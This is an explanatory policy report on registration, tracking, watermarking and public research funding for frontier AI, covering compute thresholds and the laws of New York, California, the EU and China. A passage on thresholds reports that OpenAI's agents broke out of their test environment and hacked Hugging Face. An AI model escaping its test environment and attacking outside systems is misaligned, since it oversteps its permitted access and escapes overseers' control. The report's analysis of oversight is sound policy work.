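# Registration, tracking, watermarking and public research funding: four government measures for advanced AI

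## The four measures and where they come from

Registration, tracking, watermarking and public research funding are four ways for governments to deal with the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Researchers and campaigners brought these measures into politics in 2023, and legislators in the United States and Europe have since enacted parts of them.

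Registration means that a developer must give a regulator set information, such as its name, its owners and a contact person, but does not need the regulator's approval to carry on. A rule that requires approval before a company trains or releases a model is licensing, which is a far heavier burden. A regulator cannot question or fine a company it has not identified, and nobody keeps a ready-made list of developers. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, raised this as an objection to halting AI training by law, since the government would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance and would have no easy way to work out which ones to ask.

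Tracking goes further than registration, because the state also follows what happens to powerful models and to the computers that train them. With registration alone, a company could register and then not disclose its next model, or never register at all. From the outside, a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one forecasting the weather, so the regulator might learn of the model only from a whistleblower.

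Watermarking means that developers would build a detectable mark into whatever their AI systems produce. It serves the public more than the regulator, because people often cannot tell AI-generated pictures, voices and text from the real thing. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, pointed to fraudsters who were already using AI-generated voices in financial scams. The mark is evidence only of origin, not of accuracy, since a genuine photograph with a false caption carries no mark and a marked picture may illustrate something true.

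Public research funding addresses the tendency of companies to do too little AI safety research. A company that works out how to control a powerful model pays the full cost, but once it publishes the method, its rivals and everyone else share the benefit. The Future of Life Institute compared nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with about 100 people worldwide working full time on making AI safe, though it acknowledged that the headcount was probably a lower bound. The comparison suggests an imbalance but can't measure it, because one figure is in dollars and the other is a number of people.

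### From an open letter to proposals for law

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Elon Musk.

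The pause took the headlines. Further down stood a list of what developers and policymakers should build in the meantime:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
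- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The list includes tracking, watermarking and research funding. It does not mention registration by name, though it is hard to see how an authority could track systems without knowing who makes them. Each item is only a phrase, with no threshold, agency or sum of money specified.

*Policymaking in the Pause* followed three weeks later and added detail, especially about computing power. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to let a company use large amounts of specialised computing only after it had completed a risk assessment, which is closer to licensing than to registration. Governments would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Sellers of chips and of rented computing would have to establish who their customers were. The institute included rented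 computing because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to certain destinations in 2022, and companies there had got round the rules by leasing time on machines elsewhere. The paper was less specific about money. It asked for a "significant increase" in public funding without naming a total, though it did propose that any new national AI laboratory should reserve at least 25% of its resources for safety projects.

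The US government began with the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to guard their unreleased models against theft and to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated sound and images, but not text. The watermark or record had to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. The commitments did not include a register or any monitoring of training, though the companies promised to work towards sharing information with governments and with one another.

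Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting models against theft was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

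Those zeros are weak evidence about security, because a company may have strong security and good reasons not to describe it, and some of the 16 mostly do not build their own models. They are much better evidence of a flaw in the arrangement. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had created a mechanism for monitoring the commitments, and that the wording was often too vague to show what would count as keeping them. Nearly a year and a half after the first signatures, an outsider could not tell whether several of the companies had done what they promised. This is a large part of the case for a legal duty to report. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, briefly imposed such a duty for large training runs.

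The clearest early statement of the case for registration came from scientists. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 25-author paper that appeared in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued that governments urgently needed insight into AI development. They wanted regulators to require registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout a system's life, along with incident reports, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They also wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. Their list focuses on what governments need to know, rather than what readers need to know, and does not include watermarks.

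### Objections to the list

Critics of the open letter immediately objected that nobody could do all this in six months. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, argued that a worldwide moratorium would be impossible to enforce and that six months was too short to put the regulations in place. He thought governments should use existing standards and audits, and tighten them as the technology developed. Commenting on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, one reader guessed that the list would take "6 years, not 6 months". Another, Mark Alfano, found few details about who should do what.

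The Future of Life Institute had already conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It added that the letter could help to channel the political will for them. On this reading, the list named directions and left the details for others to settle. This is a fair defence of the list but a weaker one of the pause, since a six-month halt followed by years of lawmaking would leave most of those years with neither a pause nor the measures.

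Nobody paused. By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) recorded "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The sceptical reader's guess has held up rather well, since New York's register of developers, which is one measure in one state, takes effect three years and nine months after the letter.

The charge of vagueness was also sound. Jonas Schuett, a researcher who had proposed a different kind of pause, explained the contrast in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* Under his scheme, a developer would run specific tests on a model and have to stop only if the model failed them. A legislator could draft such a rule, but someone would still have to decide which models and computers "oversight and tracking" covered and which office would be responsible for it.

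Much of the early criticism, though, was aimed at the pause rather than the four measures. Brookings objected that a halt would delay useful applications and that no US agency had clear authority to order one. Neither objection applies to a register. Watermarking had support even from people who disliked nearly everything else in the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter's writers of fearmongering about imagined future minds while ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated corporate power. But they agreed with the call for provenance and watermarking systems, and also wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

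### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are random at the start of training. A language model receives some text and predicts the next word. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The developer repeats this across trillions of words, then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, tests it, and decides whether to release it. The developer can do all of this without the help or knowledge of anyone outside the company, except whoever supplies the computers.

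Every nudge takes arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just short of 10^26, the point at which New York's RAISE Act begins to cover a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A single chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at full speed throughout.

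These numbers help to settle a disagreement from 2023. Brookings argued that secret training would be nearly impossible to detect because data and computing power are easy to get and have endless innocent uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses. The Future of Life Institute replied, in effect, that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor, because governments can measure it and only a few companies make the necessary chips. The institute's argument is stronger for frontier models. Anyone can rent a few chips, but running ten thousand of them for months is harder to hide because it requires a supplier, a building and a great deal of electricity.

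The advantage fades for older capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of 3.5 a year, or about 43 over three years. A much smaller firm can soon afford a training run that is conspicuous today, and a regulator can easily miss it.

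A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, so that it can still monitor how people use the model and change or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and alter. Neither publication nor theft of the weights can be undone. In early March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for restricted access. Six weeks later, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta still did not know who had leaked them. After such a leak, the developer's register entry remains accurate, but the regulator can no longer track the model by asking the developer about it.

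### Watermarks, metadata and labels

People use "watermark" loosely for three different things, which fail in different ways. Take a picture that an AI system has generated:

- **A watermark** is a hidden signal in the picture itself, for instance a faint pattern across the pixels. Viewers do not notice it, but a detector can find it, often even after someone has copied the file.
- **Provenance metadata** is a signed record attached to the file, which says how someone made and edited the picture. The signature exposes tampering with the record. A screenshot, however, leaves the whole record behind.
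- **A label** is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. It needs no detector, and anyone can crop it out.

The open letter called for watermarks partly "to track model leaks", which requires a mark on the model itself. A developer hides information in the weights, or trains the model to give a distinctive response to certain inputs, so that it can recognise a stolen copy. *Policymaking in the Pause* recommended that governments make such marks compulsory. They may help a company pursue a thief, but they don't show whether a video is real.

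### Where the measures stood in December 2026

By December 2026, each of the four measures had a law or a programme, though not all had taken effect. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act that creates the state's register, applies from 1 January 2027. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The same article reports $55 million for a new AI research centre at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus. Researchers there will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

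| Measure | Who must act | What the state receives | Law or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large frontier developers | Company names, addresses, main owners and contacts | New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
| Tracking | Frontier developers; in stronger proposals, also chip sellers and data centres | Reports of serious incidents; in stronger proposals, also data on training runs and chip buyers | California's SB 53 |
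| Watermarking | Companies whose systems generate content | Usually nothing; the mark is for readers and platforms | The marking duty in the European Union's AI Act |
| Public research funding | Legislatures and funding bodies | Research findings and test methods | New York's AI research centre at Binghamton |

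## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A register of AI developers needs a rule about who belongs on it. A law covering everyone who trains a model would put the same duties on OpenAI as on a student adjusting a small language model. Legislators have therefore set coverage thresholds, which apply a rule only above a certain level of compute, revenue or capability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years.

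Legislators also have to decide what kinds of business to cover. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on sellers of computing power and on auditors.

### Five criteria

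Most of these laws start from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A threshold could instead use the company's revenue, which accountants already check, but it would miss a laboratory that has billions from investors and no product. The number of users indicates how far a failure could spread, but it stays at zero until release, so a threshold based on it would leave out any model that a company uses only in-house.

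A coverage rule based on tested capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, most closely tracks the danger that concerns regulators. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a low score may only mean that the tester did not try hard. A regulator can also designate developers or models one by one, which works well for unusual cases but only covers those that officials already know about.

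The European Union's AI Act combines several of these. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria that include test results, the number of registered users, and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the Union use the model.

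### The lines in force and proposed

American legislators have mostly combined a compute threshold with a financial one. Under *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more obligations. The sponsors raised the revenue figure during the bill's passage to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly.

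New York uses the same two figures. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, according to the comparison of the three states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act, through its implementing decree, applies safety duties to systems that reach 10^26 operations and meet further conditions on how advanced and how risky they are.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set federal rules for frontier developers, also starts at 10^26. Its July 2026 text then sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over three years. Large developers have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each level carries all the duties of the levels below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. These figures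 describe only the July text, because Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Law or bill | Training compute | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year in revenue, for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
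| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year in revenue | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | None for the safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over three years, for the two higher levels | Bill in Congress |

### Working out whether a model is over the line

Suppose that a company trains a model with 400 billion weights, also known as parameters, on 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the run takes:

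6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The model is almost ten times over the European threshold and 4% short of the Californian one. The company then trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good scores. If this stage takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total comes to 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the Californian threshold too.

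The result depends on whether the law counts the later training. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words, and New York's amended act follows California's definition. The European total is also cumulative, and the European act's preamble adds the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A definition limited to the first stage would not have covered this model, although reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage. They scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

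Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and the formula counts only those active weights. A model with 3.2 trillion weights that uses an eighth of them at a time takes as much compute per token as the 400-billion-weight model above. The formula doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because generating the model's attempts, including failed ones, takes additional operations. A developer near the threshold would have to add up the operations recorded in its machines' logs.

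### What compute gets right and what it misses

Compute has several advantages for a regulator. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it ends, and usually before it starts, so duties can begin while there is still time to prepare. The amount is also hard to hide inside the firm, because engineers plan the run, the finance department pays for it, and the machines keep records. Honest accountants should arrive at about the same total, while honest testers may disagree about what a model can do.

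The main weakness is that the same amount of compute buys more ability every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods were becoming about six times more efficient annually. Bengio and colleagues' earlier figure was 2.5. The gap matters a good deal to anyone setting a threshold. Take the ability that 10^26 operations buy today:

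| | Sixfold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed after one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Compute needed after two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Time until a tenth is enough | About 15 months | About 2.5 years |

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the sixfold estimate is right, by the end of 2026 a developer could use about a tenth of the compute to match a model that was exactly at California's compute threshold when he signed it. The legislature expected something like this and warned in the findings of *California SB 53* that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.

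Distillation is a quicker way to get a capable model under the compute threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers, then trains a small model to imitate them. The small model gains much of the large one's skill, but training it may take a hundredth of the compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but SB 53 has no such clause.

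Compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses after training. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a 400-billion-weight model uses 8 × 10^14 operations for a thousand-token answer and about a hundred times as many if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. The longer reasoning may solve problems that the short answer gets wrong, but it doesn't change the training total, and so doesn't change the model's legal status.

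### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until recently the debate about thresholds relied on guesses, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a proposal to regulate models trained with at least 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put leading frontier models at about 10^27 by comparison.

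Four days later Anthropic published evidence that many of its models were far smaller than that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish then clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The low figures therefore do not come from leaving out a stage that the laws count.

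They leave room for exceptions. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" models could exclude the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, based on the likely number of chips, the price of using the models and Anthropic's probable profit margins. He now considered a total about four times lower. He thought his earlier estimate was wrong partly because he had assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster than 16-bit ones. SB 53 counts all operations equally, whatever the size of the numbers.

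If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of four, nobody outside the company can reliably tell whether a model near the 10^26 threshold is above or below it. A regulator then has to rely on the developer's own calculation, at least until someone has the power to inspect the logs.

The effect on each law depends on whether its duties attach to a company or to a model. In California and New York, one model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes its developer a frontier developer, so Anthropic remains covered as long as Fable or any other of its models exceeds that threshold. Duties that attach to particular models would not apply to an Opus model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable it was, because it would not legally be a frontier model. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would be exempt from both acts, even with tens of billions of dollars in revenue,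 because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test.

South Korea's threshold has the same gap, though the government can change the figure by decree. The European threshold is better because a model just under 10^26 is still well over 10^25, and the Commission can designate models below 10^25. But at sixfold a year, the lower threshold gives Europe only about 15 months' advantage over California.

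Nesov himself was less pessimistic. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods developed in 2026 were roughly three times as efficient, so building an equal model would still take about 10^26. If those guesses are right, the American threshold is close to the most capable public models of 2026 and well above many others that companies use every day.

### Lower lines and moving lines

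Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on McCandlish's statement. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals and would have more models between the two thresholds.

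He also argued that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold had kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked the site. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This example is less convincing because SB 53 also limits which harms a company must report. It includes a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that.

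Sacks objects to the cost. In October he attacked a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold, and said Anthropic had written the bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later added that rich laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than small ones.

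A rough calculation suggests that a threshold of 10^25 operations could eventually cover start-ups. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its full speed, needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and the price will fall. This is a good argument against using the 10^25 threshold alone, but a much weaker one against combining it with a revenue or spending test, which would exclude the start-up until it had grown.

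Any fixed number will go out of date, so another option is to let an official change it. An early version of SB 53, from July 2025, let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

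The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The same clause requires the official to set the thresholds so that they cover the developers who present catastrophic risks, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to do so. The bill requires a review at least every two years. On the sixfold annual estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 36 in that time.

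A power to raise thresholds has some use, because compute is getting cheaper and a growing number of ordinary companies could otherwise exceed a threshold meant for only a few. But after Anthropic's disclosure, the more pressing problem is capable models that fall below the threshold.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Another response is to base coverage on a company's spending instead of each model's size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed imposing duties on companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from the company's overall conduct, including how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models. A company's spending also stays high when its methods become more efficient, because it usually puts the savings into more experiments.

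The FRONTIER Act's higher levels depend partly on a company's AI spending. This includes spending on training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company records it as a running cost or an investment. Otherwise, a company might fall below the spending threshold by changing its bookkeeping. But spending matters only if the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would not meet the $50 million revenue threshold.

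SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, drops the revenue condition. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The spending test largely determines which developers are covered. The compute test mainly excludes companies that spend heavily but have never trained a large model.

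Spending tests can also miss a small company that produces something dangerous for less than $1 billion by distilling a strong model or finding a much cheaper method. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, tries to catch more of these cases by listing several measures of scale. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 operations. The longer list makes it harder for a large firm to avoid coverage by keeping one figure low, but a firm that is small on every measure would still not be covered.

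### Testing what the model can do

The same initiative would also require a capability test. A new state commission would set the level, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which reviews California's ballot proposals. A capability test avoids the efficiency problem, since a model that can plan a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether its training took 10^25 operations or 10^27. But someone must test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. If only companies already under the law have to run the tests, a small developer with a surprisingly capable model has no duty to find out. Requiring every developer to run them would impose the expense that the threshold was meant to spare small developers.

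A compromise would use a measurement that developers already make. During the first stage of training, they record a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a more efficient training method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. He meant the limits to be voluntary, but legislators could use the same measure to decide which developers and models to cover.

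*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found, using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, that the company's loss fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A threshold expressed in operations would not have registered a change in method of that kind, which explains the appeal of a threshold based on loss. But OpenAI measured loss on a private collection of its own code, so a regulator could not compare the results with another company's. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment difficulties, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's position.

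California may come to rely less on thresholds. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards that applied to everyone would remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold. They would also burden a student with a small language model, unless they were lighter for developers whose models could do little harm.

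## Registering developers and models

Once a legislature has decided which developers a law covers, it has to decide what they must file. Some registers list companies and others list models. A company may keep the same name and address for ten years while it trains, alters and retires dozens of models, so a list of companies rarely needs updating but leaves out most of what a safety official wants to know. The table compares both kinds of register with licensing.

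| | What the developer does | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | Files its name, owners and contacts | Write to the right person, send a bill, fine a company that fails to file |
| Registering a model | Files details of each covered model, such as its training compute and test results | Connect an incident to a model, compare models, prepare for a new one |
| Licensing | Applies and waits for a decision | Refuse, attach conditions, withdraw permission |

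New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new register of AI developers, also licenses firms that deal in virtual currency. Such a firm needs a "bitlicense", as the trade publication Dodd Frank Update explains. Under the regulation, which Justia reproduces, the applicant must supply its insurance policies, its method of valuing currency and proof that it has met its state tax obligations. It must also show that it will comply with all the rules once licensed, and the department's head then decides whether to grant the licence. An AI developer that files with the department doesn't have to wait for a decision or show in advance that it will comply.

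### New York's disclosure statement

The register was a late addition to New York's RAISE Act. S 8828, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, added it, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The bill also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to run the register. The office can write its own rules, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

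The procedure is in section 1428 of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes. A company goes through it roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether it has to file. The duty falls on any large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. Firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are outside the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
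2. It logs in to the state's portal. DIGIT opened this on 10 November 2026 and the deadline is 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so the first companies have 52 days.
3. It gives its identity, every name it does business under, the address of its headquarters and the address of each office it has in the state.
4. It lists its owners. A private company names everyone who holds 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company names only those who hold 50% or more.
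5. It names a first, second and third contact. The first receives inquiries from DIGIT and from other parts of government.
6. It pays a share of what the state spends on administering the law.
7. It files again after two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or if any of the information changes materially.

DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 12 November, the portal was behind a login and the state had not named any registrants. This is weak evidence about compliance, since the deadline was still seven weeks away.

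The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies, which must name every investor with a 5% stake. Public companies must name only shareholders with half the stock. Few large public companies have such a shareholder, so most of them can leave that part of the form blank. A private developer that went public would probably no longer have to name any investors.

A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus whatever it owes towards the running costs. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register. The higher fines that Chip Dispatch reported, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, come from a different section, on lawsuits by the attorney general. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters what action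 New York would take against companies that did not register. A large developer may well care more about the embarrassment of being absent from a public list than about the daily fine.

The form's biggest omission is that section 1428's list of contents doesn't require developers to name their models. This looks like an oversight, because the renewal rule makes a company file again when a frontier model changes owner, but an official comparing the old and new statements might not be able to tell which model that was. DIGIT may be able to fix this without the legislature. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a rule asking for a list of models would seem to fit that wording.

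### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a provider (the act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) to notify the European Commission about each model that will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, within two weeks of knowing that it will. The Commission states in its guidelines that a notification may be due before training is complete, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It reasons that a large training run takes considerable planning and that a developer has to allocate the computing power in advance, as the trade news site PPC Land reported.

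Suppose a company commits 10,000 chips to a four-month run. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the run will total about 4 × 10^25 operations and pass the threshold after 29 days. The company knew this when it committed the chips, so the two weeks start then, and the notification is due before the model reaches the threshold.

The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving the estimated compute and the method of calculating it, as PPC Land also reported. The provider sends the documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. Firms that alter other companies' models may also have to notify if the alteration used more than a third of the original training compute, or a third of 10^25 operations for the models with extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines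 for GPAI Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can dispute its model's classification but can succeed only "exceptionally", with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments based on the model's specific characteristics. If the arguments fail, the classification and its extra duties remain. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can classify it on its own initiative. A provider whose model the Commission has designated using the act's wider criteria can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

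The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list, and there is little public information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the Commission's response to a series of incidents with AI agents, states that in September 2026 the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. This suggests that no up-to-date list was easy to consult.

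The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has meanwhile been collecting information by letter. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. The requests reached more than 30 companies, and Cornelißen reports that most of these were not already in informal contact with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which suggests that officials already had some idea of who they were. Most developers are under the threshold and never have to notify the AI Office, so it can find out about them only by asking.

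Unreleased models are another gap. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack was still in testing. The guidelines narrow this gap for a company that plans to sell its model, since it may have to notify during training. But a company that builds a powerful model only for its own researchers can argue that it will never place it on the market and so has nothing to notify.

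### China's filing system

China has the longest public list of the three and uses it for a different purpose. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement covers almost any chatbot, but not a model that a company uses only in-house.

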